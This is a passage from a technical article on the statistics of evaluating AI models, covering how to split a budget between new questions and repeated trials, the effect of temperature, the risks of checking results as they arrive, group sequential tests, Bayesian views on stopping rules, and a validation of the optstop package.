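With a fixed total of $N=nK$ answers, asking new questions reduces the variance more than repeating trials, whatever the success probabilities are. The variance is $\mathrm{Var}(x)/n+E[\sigma^2]/N$. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the answers, and it is smallest when every answer goes to a new question. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 400 answers in which the variance between questions is five times the trial variance. Four trials on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 trials on each of 10. When the success probabilities are evenly spread, so that the trial variance is twice the variance between questions, the standard error is still 62% lower.

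But new questions often cost more than repeats, because someone has to write and check them or set up a software environment. Suppose each new question costs as much as $c$ trials, on top of the trials it receives. A budget worth $T$ trials then buys $T/(c+K)$ questions, and the variance is

$$\frac{(c+K)\big(\mathrm{Var}(x)+E[\sigma^2]/K\big)}{T}.$$

Multiplied out, the numerator has one term that grows with $K$, $K\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$, and one that shrinks, $c\,E[\sigma^2]/K$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

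$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{E[\sigma^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}}.$$

In the evenly spread case, the ratio of the variances is 2, so if adding a question uses as much of the budget as 8 trials, each question should get 4 trials. A budget equivalent to 1,200 trials then covers 100 questions and gives a standard error of 3.5 points. With the same budget, the standard error is 4.3 points for one trial on each of 133 questions and 3.9 points for ten trials on each of 67.

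### Measured variances

The best split depends on the two variances, which differ a lot between benchmarks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran models 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. They calculated the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the single-trial variance that comes from differences between questions. Repeated trials can remove at most the rest of the variance.

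| Benchmark and model | Share from questions | Most that repeats can remove |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1, GPT-5 | 77% | 23% |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-5 | 63% | 37% |
| GAIA level 3, GPT-4o | 30% | 70% |
| FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 29% |
| FRAMES, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69% | 31% |
| FRAMES, GPT-5 | 50% | 50% |

Most of these shares are well above one third, the share in the evenly spread case, so Miller's reductions of 1/3 and 1/2 for two and four trials are optimistic for most of these models. Voice agents are an exception. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), trials contributed 40% to 80% of the variance on metrics graded by a language model and 53% to 100% on metrics computed by fixed rules.

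Repeated trials also matter more when two models answer the same questions, because pairing removes much of the variance from question difficulty but none of the trial error. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the question part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the trial part, so repeating trials could remove more than 80% of the variance. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the question part was only about a sixth of the trial part. Averaging 36 trials per question instead of running one would let an evaluator detect differences about a quarter as large.

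An evaluator can estimate both variances from a small pilot with at least two trials per question. The variance of the questions' average scores overestimates $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ because each average contains trial error, so the evaluator must subtract $E[\sigma^2]/K$. Mustahsan and colleagues did not subtract this term, and their estimate of the question share for GPT-4o on GAIA level 3 was 43% with two trials and 30% with 64. In a paired comparison that Wang simulated from MATH500 results, with five trials per question, omitting this correction gave a 70% error in the question variance even with 2,000 questions.

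*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested such planning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A pilot of 30 questions led to a plan that used the 170 remaining questions first and then varied the wording of the prompt. At the same cost, running every question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan. Running each question once did well until the questions ran out, but the plan then eventually halved the error by averaging over prompts. This gain applies only if the evaluator wants an average over prompt wordings. Differences in wording changed accuracy by up to 1.4 points.

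When language models grade the answers, the budget must also cover grading. For three systems in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from grading, so the benchmark keeps its panel of graders fixed and collects more answers. By contrast, Messing found that the choice of grader contributed 44% of the variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

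### Dividing trials within a fixed benchmark

When estimating the fixed-benchmark mean, the only error comes from variation between trials. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs per agent, assuming a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, or between 8 and 51 across the range of standard deviations they observed. These runs show which agent is better on the benchmark's 500 issues. When estimating the population mean, more runs don't reduce the $\omega^2/n$ term. If $\omega^2$ is 1/12, the detectable difference on 500 questions can't fall below 3.6 points.

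One trial per question can't show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, so Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, run some questions a second time. They tested this on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using five runs on each of 880 tasks, and estimated the average of all 4,400 results. With a budget of 1,100 results, they drew one for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two results rarely disagree, the unseen runs are unlikely to change the score much, so the interval can be narrow. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 results drawn at random from all 4,400, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

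The advantage disappeared for longer runs. When a run consisted of up to two attempts by an agent, the method gave wider intervals than random draws in 138 of 144 comparisons. Skipping some tasks to run more second trials widened the LiveCodeBench intervals by about 30%.

An evaluator can also give more trials to questions with less predictable results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI capability, recommends *Neyman allocation*, which gives each question trials in proportion to the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its results, estimated from a few initial trials. If the success probabilities are evenly spread and known, this reduces the variance by only about 7% compared with equal numbers of trials. If 80% of the questions always give the same result and the model answers the rest correctly half the time, the reduction is 80%.

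However, the initial trials can bias the result. If every question gets two initial trials and the model solves a particular question 80% of the time, the two results have a 68% chance of agreeing. When they agree, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the question gets no more trials. Sampling stops after two successes far more often than after two failures, so if the initial answers count toward the score, the estimate for this question averages about 90%. It is safer to run some new trials on every question after the initial ones and calculate the score from the new trials alone.

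### Why not lower the temperature?

Setting the temperature to zero removes trial error, but in Miller's true-or-false example from the first section it also triples the variance between questions. Getting an interval of ±2.5 points then requires 1,537 questions, no matter how many trials each one gets. At the original temperature, 615 questions with ten trials each are enough.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. Miller also considers success probabilities spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, which average 66.7%. At temperature zero, the model is right on the three quarters of questions where its success probability exceeds one half, so its score rises to 75%. The variance between questions grows fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. If users run the model at its original temperature, the score is 8.3 points too high for them, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

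Measurements on real models show both effects. On CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise at 0.8 was trial error, which repeated trials could reduce, while most of it at 0.2 was variation between questions. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues measured average scores of 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, using the same agent software. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 percentage points at both temperatures.

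## What goes wrong when results are checked as they arrive?

The right sample size depends on results that evaluators don't have yet, so they often run some of the questions, inspect the scores and then decide whether to run more. Each inspection is a *look*, and the rule for deciding whether to continue is the *stopping rule*. The tests and intervals described so far assume a single look at a sample size chosen in advance. With more looks, their error rates are higher than stated.

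Suppose two models are equally good. An evaluator compares them at the 5% level after 500 questions and again after 1,000, and declares a winner if either test is significant. The first test alone produces a false winner 5% of the time, and adding the second raises the total to 8.3%. The total would be 9.75% if the tests used separate sets of questions, but the second test reuses the first 500, so the two results tend to agree.

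Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the error rate for larger numbers of looks in 1969. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the figures for normally distributed results. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives those for matched pairs in which one side wins, with a look after every pair. The second case resembles McNemar's test with a look after every disagreement between two models.

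| Looks, each at the 5% level | Error rate, normal results | Error rate, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 11% |
| 50 | 32% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 23% |

Comparisons scored as wins and losses give lower false positive rates because the exact test can't reach significance before the sixth disagreement, but this only protects the evaluator from false positives in the earliest checks.

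For normal results, the error rate is 53% after 1,000 looks and approaches 100% as the looks continue, so an evaluator who can keep adding questions indefinitely will eventually find a "significant" difference between any two equal models. This happens because the z-scores at $n$ questions and at a larger number $m$ have a correlation of only $\sqrt{n/m}$. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the correlation is 0.1, and the evaluator has a nearly independent chance of a false alarm.

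Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, measured the effect on a simulated leaderboard where six equally accurate models answered 2,000 questions. At each look at the results, they compared every pair of models, using Holm's correction to keep the error rate for the whole set of comparisons at 5%. With one planned look, they wrongly declared at least one pair different in 3.3% of runs with the exact McNemar test and 3.6% with the paired z-test. With 200 equally spaced looks, the rates rose to 30% and 51%.

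The early looks probably explain much of the gap between the two tests. If one model wins five of the first ten questions and loses none, its paired z-score is 3.0, which passes Holm's strictest threshold for six models, even though a fair coin gives five heads in a row 3% of the time. Error rates are also highest when the models are exactly tied. When the models differed by gaps of 0.4 points, so that only a reversed order was false, the rates with 200 looks were 4.6% and 11.7%.

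### Stopping at a winner or at a narrow interval

The harm from checking results as they arrive depends on the evaluator's rule for stopping. Stopping when a difference becomes significant favours leads that are too large by chance, because the evaluation ends before further questions can correct them but continues when a lead is too small by chance.

Stopping early distorts true findings as well as false ones. Suppose model A is really 3 points better than model B, and the paired standard error is 3.5 points after 200 questions and 2.5 after 400. An evaluator who checks the results at both stages can stop at the first only if the observed lead is at least 6.9 points. Anyone who stops there and correctly concludes that A is better therefore reports more than twice the true lead.

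Stopping when an interval is narrow enough is much safer, because the decision depends on the interval's width and not on where it lies. For normal results with a known standard deviation, the width depends only on the number of questions, so the sample size is effectively fixed in advance and the ordinary interval keeps its coverage. With right-or-wrong answers, the width also depends a little on the score. A target of ±5 points takes 385 questions if the observed score is 50%, and 381 if it is 45% or 55%, so luck barely changes the stopping point. Luck matters more when scores are near 0 or 100%, as the next section explains.

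### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians answer that the stopping rule is irrelevant, since the posterior is the same whatever the rule was. The argument was already old when statisticians debated it in London in 1959, in a discussion that appears in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). One of their examples has six successes in a hundred trials. One experimenter may have planned a hundred trials, while another planned to continue until the sixth success, which happened to come on the hundredth. If $p$ is the success rate, the probabilities of the two results are

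$$\binom{100}{6}p^6(1-p)^{94}\quad\text{and}\quad\binom{99}{5}p^6(1-p)^{94}.$$

The two experimenters' likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, which cancels in Bayes's theorem, so with the same prior they get the same posterior. The same is true for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. However, a frequentist's unbiased estimate differs, from 6/100 for the first experimenter to 5/99 for the second.

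Peter Armitage accepted the mathematics but thought it counted against Bayesian methods. He argued that if an investigator deliberately stops when the data have moved far enough from a hypothesis, anyone who doesn't know about the stopping rule will be misled. He also suspected that a Bayesian who sampled for long enough could get a posterior with the true value as far out in its tail as they liked.

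L. J. Savage replied with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. Each red ball drawn (and put back) triples the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each black one divides them by three. Someone determined to show that the urn is mostly red must draw three more red balls than black to raise the odds more than tenfold. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1/27, however long the drawing goes on. More generally, the chance of ever multiplying the odds on a false hypothesis by ten is at most 1/10.

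But when a hypothesis covers many possible values, the 1/10 is an average over the prior. Savage gave the example of a quantity whose prior is spread broadly around zero. If its true value is very slightly negative, someone determined to keep sampling is almost sure to convince the Bayesian that it is positive. Savage did not consider this a flaw, because the Bayesian had started out nearly certain that the value was not so close to zero.

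David Cox objected that such a prior partly prejudges the issue, because it gives little probability to small departures from zero. Savage replied that one should choose a better prior rather than fall back on significance tests, which are incompatible with every prior. Savage had learned the principle from George Barnard in 1952, and at first thought it a scandal that a professional could propose it. By 1959 Barnard held a middle position, that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing among specified hypotheses but relevant when checking a single hypothesis with no stated alternative.

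### What the posterior guarantees

The same problem arises when two language models, A and B, are nearly equal. Suppose an analyst puts a uniform prior on A's chance of winning a disagreement with B. The analyst checks the results after every disagreement and stops when the 95% credible interval excludes 50%, or after 20 disagreements. Five straight wins are enough to stop. If the models are equally good, the final interval excludes the true value in 17.5% of runs, compared with 4.1% if the analyst checks only once, after 20 disagreements.

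If A's true chance of winning varied from one comparison to the next as the uniform prior assumes, 95% of the final intervals would still contain that chance. Few would wrongly exclude 50%, because the prior gives only a 2% probability to true chances between 49% and 51%. The prior poorly describes a leaderboard where many leading models are close together.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, show the same distinction in simulations. They first repeated an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that the effect came from a given prior. Each run continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until there were 25 observations. Among runs that ended with a particular value of the odds, the two hypotheses had been true in about that proportion. *Optional Stopping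 with Bayes Factors* (2018) treats this property, called *calibration*, for arbitrary stopping rules.

In Rouder's experiment, the simulated effects came from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald ran a similar test with the true effect fixed at 0.3 standard deviations. With a fixed sample size, the reported odds were slightly off. When sampling could stop as soon as the reported odds reached 10 to 1, the reported odds in runs that stopped early were on average well above the true odds.

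This matters because few analysts believe their priors literally. One common default prior for a success rate makes values within 1 point of 0 or 100% ten times as probable as values within 1 point of 50%. de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would take a bet it favors, winning 11 cents if the rate is near 0 or 100% and losing a dollar if it is near 50%. Most refused. This prior also changes with the stopping rule, so an analysis that uses it depends on the rule.

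A subjective Bayesian who actually holds the stated prior can therefore ignore the stopping rule. Someone who publishes results for readers with other priors can't rely on this, because those readers need to know how the method performs when the models are close. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) says that in a frequentist analysis, leaving out the stopping rule "is really no better than making up data".

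Savage's better prior is part of the solution. The analyst can give half of the prior probability to the hypothesis that the models are equal and spread the rest uniformly. A then needs eight straight wins, instead of five, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against equality. If the models are exactly equal, the chance of ever reaching those odds is at most 5%, whatever the stopping rule. A later section builds on this bound to explain confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid no matter how often the results are checked.

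### Planning a few looks

Evaluators who want to keep an ordinary significance test can use *group sequential testing*, a method from clinical trials. They schedule a few looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each, so that the chance of a false alarm at any of them is 5% in total. Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time:

| Planned looks | Threshold for the p-value at each look |
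|---|---|
| 2 | 2.94% |
| 3 | 2.21% |
| 5 | 1.58% |
| 10 | 1.06% |
| 20 | 0.75% |

Simply dividing 5% by five looks would give 1%. Pocock's threshold can be less strict because successive looks share most of their data.

Pocock illustrates the method with a trial of two drug combinations against lymphoma, treated as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the first look, after 25 patients, tumours had shrunk in 3 of 14 patients on one treatment and 5 of 11 on the other, a difference far from significant. The gap was smaller at the second and third looks, and at the fourth the p-value was between 5% and 10%. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients and 31 of 59, with a p-value of about 4%. This would be significant in a single planned test, but it is above the 1.58% threshold for five looks, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

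O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that start very strict and relax over time. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* compares their rule with Pocock's, which keeps the required z-score constant. O'Brien and Fleming's rule in effect keeps the required running total of the differences constant. With five looks, its z-score thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, compared with 2.41 at every look for Pocock's.

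The next table applies both rules to a comparison of two language models on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, checking the results after every 200. The assumed paired standard error is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of questions, consistent with Wang's rule of thumb for models near 50% accuracy.

| Questions so far | Lead needed, Pocock | Lead needed, O'Brien-Fleming |
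|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.5 points | 16.1 points |
| 400 | 6.0 points | 8.1 points |
| 600 | 4.9 points | 5.4 points |
| 800 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |

Under O'Brien-Fleming, a model's lead must be about 32 correct answers to be significant at any look. A lead of 10 points after 200 questions would end the evaluation under Pocock's rule but not under O'Brien-Fleming. A final lead of 3.5 points would be significant under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Pocock's rule, because O'Brien-Fleming's threshold at the last look is only slightly higher than the 3.1 points required in a single planned test.

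Looks also affect the sample size. For 90% power, Pocock's five-look design has a maximum sample 21% larger than that of a single test. But if the true difference is as large as the one planned for, the evaluation usually stops early, and the average sample is 31% smaller than a single test's. Two looks reduce it by 22% and ten by only 33%, so there is little reason to look often. If the models are equal, most runs continue to the enlarged maximum, and the average sample is larger than a single test's. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations of right-or-wrong outcomes in which O'Brien-Fleming designs with one look before the end raised the maximum by only 0.4% to 3.8%. These designs suit an evaluator who expects to run the whole benchmark but wants a chance to stop early. Pocock's rule is better when each answer is expensive and the gap may be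 large.

Both rules require a fixed schedule. *Alpha spending*, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, allows the number and timing of the looks to change. The evaluator decides in advance how much of the 5% may be used by each stage of data collection, and calculates each threshold when the look takes place. But as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* warns, the decision to look must not depend on the results. An evaluator who adds a look because the last p-value was nearly significant can still inflate the error rate.

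### Group sequential tests on a leaderboard

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, apply Pocock's method to model evaluation. Their software tests a first sample of 600 questions, adds batches of 100 and checks the results after each batch. Users can combine six reasons to stop:

- The difference between two models is significant.
- The two models are equivalent within a declared margin.
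- The interval around one model's score is narrow enough.
- The score is clearly above or below a required threshold.
- A difference large enough to matter has become unlikely.
- Further questions barely narrow the interval.

The data came from the Open VLM Leaderboard, which covered 206 vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) and 31 benchmarks. The experiments used six of those benchmarks, with about 14,400 questions in total, and averaged the six scores with equal weight. Stopping when the interval reached ±2.5 points used 20% of the questions, compared with about 15% for ±3 points and about half for ±1.5 points. Stopping at diminishing returns used 56% and left the interval only 0.13 points wider on each side. Questions added near the end narrowed the interval so little partly because most of the uncertainty came from the smaller benchmarks, which count as much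 as the large ones.

The 80% saving shows that the full set is far larger than a rough estimate requires, but not that repeated looks are efficient. The formula in the section on planning gives 1,537 questions, divided equally among the six benchmarks, as enough for ±2.5 points even in the worst case. That is 11% of the full set, while the adaptive evaluation used 20%. Pocock's correction probably accounts for part of the difference, since going from 600 to 14,400 questions in batches of 100 allows up to 139 looks. An evaluator who stops only for precision hardly needs the correction, but it is worth using when the same run may also stop because a model looks better.

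Comparing two models is closer to the intended use of group sequential tests. Arviv and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs from the top 50 models. When the gap exceeded 2 points, the evaluation usually stopped with at least 60% of the questions unused. When the gap was below 1.2 points, even the full set was typically not enough to separate the models. The method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. But the adaptive evaluation could continue to 14,400 questions, so much of its advantage comes from having more data available. Another test, of whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, used 63% of the questions on average.

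Arviv and colleagues report how many questions their method saved, but not how often it reached a false conclusion. They also didn't correct for comparing many pairs, so the 5% error rate applies to each pair separately and not to a ranking built from them.

They add that in principle "a user can stop for any reason" without losing the statistical guarantees. Yet they explicitly assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance, and Khosravi and Huo point out that the guarantee holds only at scheduled looks. Both claims can be right because Pocock's threshold limits the overall chance of a false alarm across all the planned looks, so skipping the later ones can't increase it. A user may stop at a scheduled look because money has run out or the leader seems obvious, but may declare a winner only if the result has passed the strict threshold.

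A threshold corrected for repeated looks keeps the total error rate at 5% only if the evaluator doesn't extend the planned schedule for any reason. If an evaluator plans five looks, finds no significant result and then adds five more with batches of the same size at the same 1.58% threshold, the total error rate rises to about 7%. With unlimited extensions, it approaches 100%. Keeping to the schedule is easy on a benchmark with a fixed number of questions and a fixed batch size, because the number of looks is known from the start. An evaluator departs from the schedule by adding another dataset or running more trials per question because the first result was close. Evaluators who want to be able to add data in this way need a method that doesn't depend on a schedule.

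## How does an evaluation stop at a chosen precision?

Evaluators who want to measure one model's score, rather than find the better of two models, can run trials in batches and stop when the interval around the estimate is narrower than the precision target. They update the estimate and recompute the interval after each batch. Hariri and colleagues suggest using Bayes@N in this way, since its interval can be recomputed from updated counts alone.

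*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) adds two limits for evaluations of models that write software. The loop can't stop before a minimum number of runs, and it ends when a token budget runs out, even if the interval is still too wide.

### An interval that can't collapse

This loop should not use the normal approximation. If a model answers its first five questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the loop stops and reports a score of 100% with a margin of error of zero. For a model with a true success rate of 90%, this happens in 59% of evaluations that first check after five questions. Waiting until 30 questions for the first check reduces this to 4%, but for a model with a true rate of 98%, it still happens in 55% of evaluations.

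The Beta posterior doesn't have this fault. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval after $n$ straight successes runs from $0.025^{1/(n+1)}$ to $0.975^{1/(n+1)}$. It first gets narrower than 5 points at $n=71$, when it runs from 95.0% to just under 100%. The Wilson interval, which Ortin recommends for right-or-wrong results, needs 73 straight successes to get narrower than 5 points.

Even with a sound formula, luck affects when an evaluation stops if scores are near 0 or 100%. With the Beta interval, a single wrong answer raises the number of trials needed from 71 to 104. A lucky run of correct answers therefore ends the evaluation before later errors can lower the score, while early errors prolong it.

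*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that stopping once an ordinary confidence interval is narrow enough keeps the stated coverage as the sample grows without limit. This guarantee does not extend to small samples. The inventor of an earlier method assumed that the confidence level still held once the interval had shrunk below the target, which *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) describes as a fundamental flaw.

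*Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) describes a rule by Jesse Frey that restores the guarantee with a small correction, for estimating a success rate to within 5 points at 95% confidence. To decide when to stop, the analyst adds six imaginary successes and six imaginary failures to the results and uses an error level of 4.33% instead of 5% in the normal formula. The reported interval is the observed score plus or minus 5 points. The evaluation takes at least 91 trials, even if every answer is correct, and at most 409. A fixed sample planned for a score of 50% needs 385.

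Yaacoub and colleagues also calculated a rule that minimizes the average number of trials. They worked backwards from the last possible trial, weighing one more trial against the expected gain in coverage. In one example with the same 5-point margin, their rule never stops before trial 59 and always stops by trial 561. When they tuned each method to have at least 95% coverage at every success rate, a fixed sample needed up to almost eight times as many trials as their rule. The simpler Bayesian method, which stops once the posterior probability of the interval is high enough, needed up to 30% more trials than their rule for success rates near 50%.

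### How optstop works

*Knowing When to Stop*, by Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presents optstop, an open-source package that runs a Bayesian version of the loop inside Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Optstop has two precision targets. It stops running trials on a question when the interval for the model's success rate on that question is narrow enough. It also skips all remaining trials for a group of questions, usually the questions in one task for one model, when the interval for the group's average is narrow enough. Evaluators can define smaller groups, for example by difficulty, and each group stops independently.

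Both levels use 97% intervals by default, so a target width of 5 points means plus or minus 2.5 points at 97% confidence. With right-or-wrong grading, a single question hardly ever meets such a target. Its interval is still about 25 points wide after ten straight successes, and getting below 5 points takes nearly 60 straight successes. If each question has at most ten trials, any reduction in trials has to come from stopping at the group level.

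For a group with right-or-wrong grading, optstop fits a hierarchical model in which the success rate $\theta_i$ on question $i$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}=\mu+\sigma z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a standard normal variable, $\mu$ sets the typical success rate and $\sigma$ the spread between questions. After every so many trials, optstop draws samples from the posterior and computes the interval for

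$$\Theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i,$$

the average over the run's $N$ questions.

Pilditch justifies repeated checking with the Bayesian principle from the previous section, that the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule. The principle holds for the group model, which has a fixed prior, but not strictly for single questions, because optstop adjusts each question's prior to that question's own results. Pilditch acknowledges this and relies on the prior's influence fading as trials accumulate.

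Continuous scores, such as a similarity between 0 and 1, get much the same treatment, except that the model uses each question's average score. For ordinal scores, such as ratings from 0 to 10, optstop estimates the most common rating instead of the mean, because the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 7 to 8. Neighbouring ratings are 10 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, so a 5-point target requires the same rating to be the most common in at least 97% of posterior draws.

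A few early answers with the same rating could produce such a narrow interval by chance. The package therefore also computes the entropy of the ratings, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and doesn't accept the narrow interval if the entropy exceeds 80% of its maximum. Some models' ratings really are spread out, and for these optstop stops once it has measured the entropy to within about 5% of its range.

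For right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the package has a fallback in case the interval narrows too slowly. It fits a straight line to the last 15 widths and stops when the line is almost flat, with a slope below 0.00001 per update. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the curve always flattens, but four times as many trials would still halve the width. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a plain-language introduction to the package, therefore overstates when it says that at this point "the data has nothing more to tell us".

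The fallback's default setting is also so strict that it will rarely matter. If optstop updates every ten trials, a group with a score near 50% needs more than 8,000 trials before the curve is flat enough to trigger the fallback, and by then the group's interval is only about 2 points wide. When Pilditch tested the fallback with a limit 100 times looser, it stopped all nine simulated evaluations after 19% to 25% of the planned trials, whether the precision target was 5 points or half a point.

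The procedure assumes that questions come in random order. If a benchmark begins with its easiest questions, stopping early will give a score that is too high. Inspect can shuffle the questions, but the evaluator has to turn this on.

### The validation experiment

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, one for each combination of three score types and three levels of performance (low, middle and high). Each setting had about 200 questions, with ten trials per question and a precision target of 5 points. The models completed every planned trial while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. For the ordinal and continuous scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered questions from WritingBench. Cutting off its answers at 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens produced the three levels of performance.

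| Setting | Trials used | Trials removed | What stopped it | Equivalent to full run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong, low (MATH Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 318 | 84% | Width | Undecided |
| Right-or-wrong, middle (GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o) | 815 | 59% | Width | Undecided |
| Right-or-wrong, high (MMLU, GPT-4o) | about 460 | 77% | Width | Yes |
| Ordinal, low | about 490 | 75% | Most common rating | Yes |
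| Ordinal, middle | 857 | 57% | Entropy | Yes |
| Ordinal, high | 152 | 92% | Most common rating | Undecided |
| Continuous, low | 54 | 97% | Width | Yes |
| Continuous, middle | 142 | 93% | Width | Yes |
| Continuous, high | 100 | 95% | Width | Yes |

The fallback stopped none of them. In the middle ordinal setting, the entropy was 79.6% of its maximum, just low enough to pass the check, but it was still unclear which of two neighbouring ratings was the most common. The package stopped there because it had measured the entropy precisely enough.

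On a scale from 0 to 1, stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. For the last column, Pilditch compared each question's average in the shortened run with its average in the full run, and checked whether the mean difference fell within a region of practical equivalence, set at plus or minus 2 points for right-or-wrong and continuous scores. Six settings passed and three were undecided. Pilditch then pooled all nine in a hierarchical model, estimated the overall effect at +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003, and on that basis counts all nine as equivalent.

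The pooled result is good evidence that stopping early doesn't systematically raise or lower scores. It is much weaker evidence about the error in any one evaluation, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. For GPQA Diamond alone, the 94% interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +0.7 points. The interval for the high ordinal setting, from −1.1 points to just below zero, fits within the pooled analysis's 2-point margin even without pooling. That setting's own test used a narrower margin of 0.1 on the ten-point rating scale, or 1 point out of 100.

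The question-by-question comparison also leaves out the questions that a shortened run never reached. In the low continuous setting, optstop stopped after 54 of the 200 questions, so the test covers only those 54. In the high continuous setting, scores on the 100 questions in both runs differed by only 0.3 points on average, but the overall score changed by 2.2 points, mostly because the shortened run left out the other 100 questions.

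The savings depend on how many trials were originally planned, and would be much smaller with three trials per question instead of ten. Pilditch also took fixed-size samples from the same data, with as many trials as optstop had used. In the right-or-wrong and continuous settings, their averages over 100 random orders were within 1.7 points of the full score. Two thousand trials were more than a 5-point interval required, and any random sample of the right size would have done about as well. Optstop's benefit is finding that size during the run.

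The share of ordinal trials that optstop removed depended on question order. It removed 96% to 97% when Pilditch replayed each dataset in 15 random orders, compared with 57% to 92% in the original order. The ordinal intervals also often excluded the full run's mean score. In the low setting they excluded it all 15 times, because the most common rating was 1 and the mean was 1.1. An evaluator can still report the mean after an ordinal run stops, but needs a separate interval for it.

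AISI recommends trying the package on a finished evaluation first, then letting it record its decisions during a full run, and only then letting it stop a live evaluation. Evaluators can see the likely saving on their own benchmark this way before they give up any data.

### Targets that more trials can't reach

A precision target for the population mean may be impossible to reach on a given benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model's success rates on them have a standard deviation of 0.35, then even unlimited trials leave a 97% interval with a width of

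$$2\times2.17\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{198}}=0.108,$$

or about 11 points. A loop with a 5-point target and no budget would run forever. Reaching the target would take at least 923 questions, however many trials each one gets.

The fixed-benchmark mean has no such limit. If the model averages 50%, about 960 trials spread evenly over the same 198 questions give a 5-point interval. In the validation experiment, optstop stopped on GPQA Diamond after 815 trials, which is possible only because $\Theta$ is an average over the run's own questions. Pilditch calls $\Theta$ a population mean, so a reader could easily think the narrow interval applies to graduate-level science questions in general. With a standard deviation of 0.35, a 5-point interval obtained this way would contain the true population mean only about 64% of the time.

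Ortin's experiment shows the same gap with an explicit target for precision. Two models repeatedly answered all 164 programming problems in HumanEval at a temperature of 2.0, which Ortin chose to make their results vary more. Each model had to complete at least 30 full runs and continue until the 95% interval for its average score was at most 1 point wide. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, stopped at the minimum of 30. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, needed 67 runs, or nearly 11,000 solutions.

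Ortin states that these intervals apply only to the fixed set of 164 problems. For Qwen's average of 82.4%, the formulas from the first section give a 95% interval for the population mean that is about 8.5 points wide. The interval was 11.7 points wide after the first run, so the next 66 runs narrowed it by only about a quarter.

An evaluator who wants to estimate the population mean should therefore use a small pilot to estimate the spread between questions, then calculate the narrowest possible interval before setting a target width. If the target is narrower than that interval, the evaluator should spend the money on new questions.

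### Narrow intervals with low coverage

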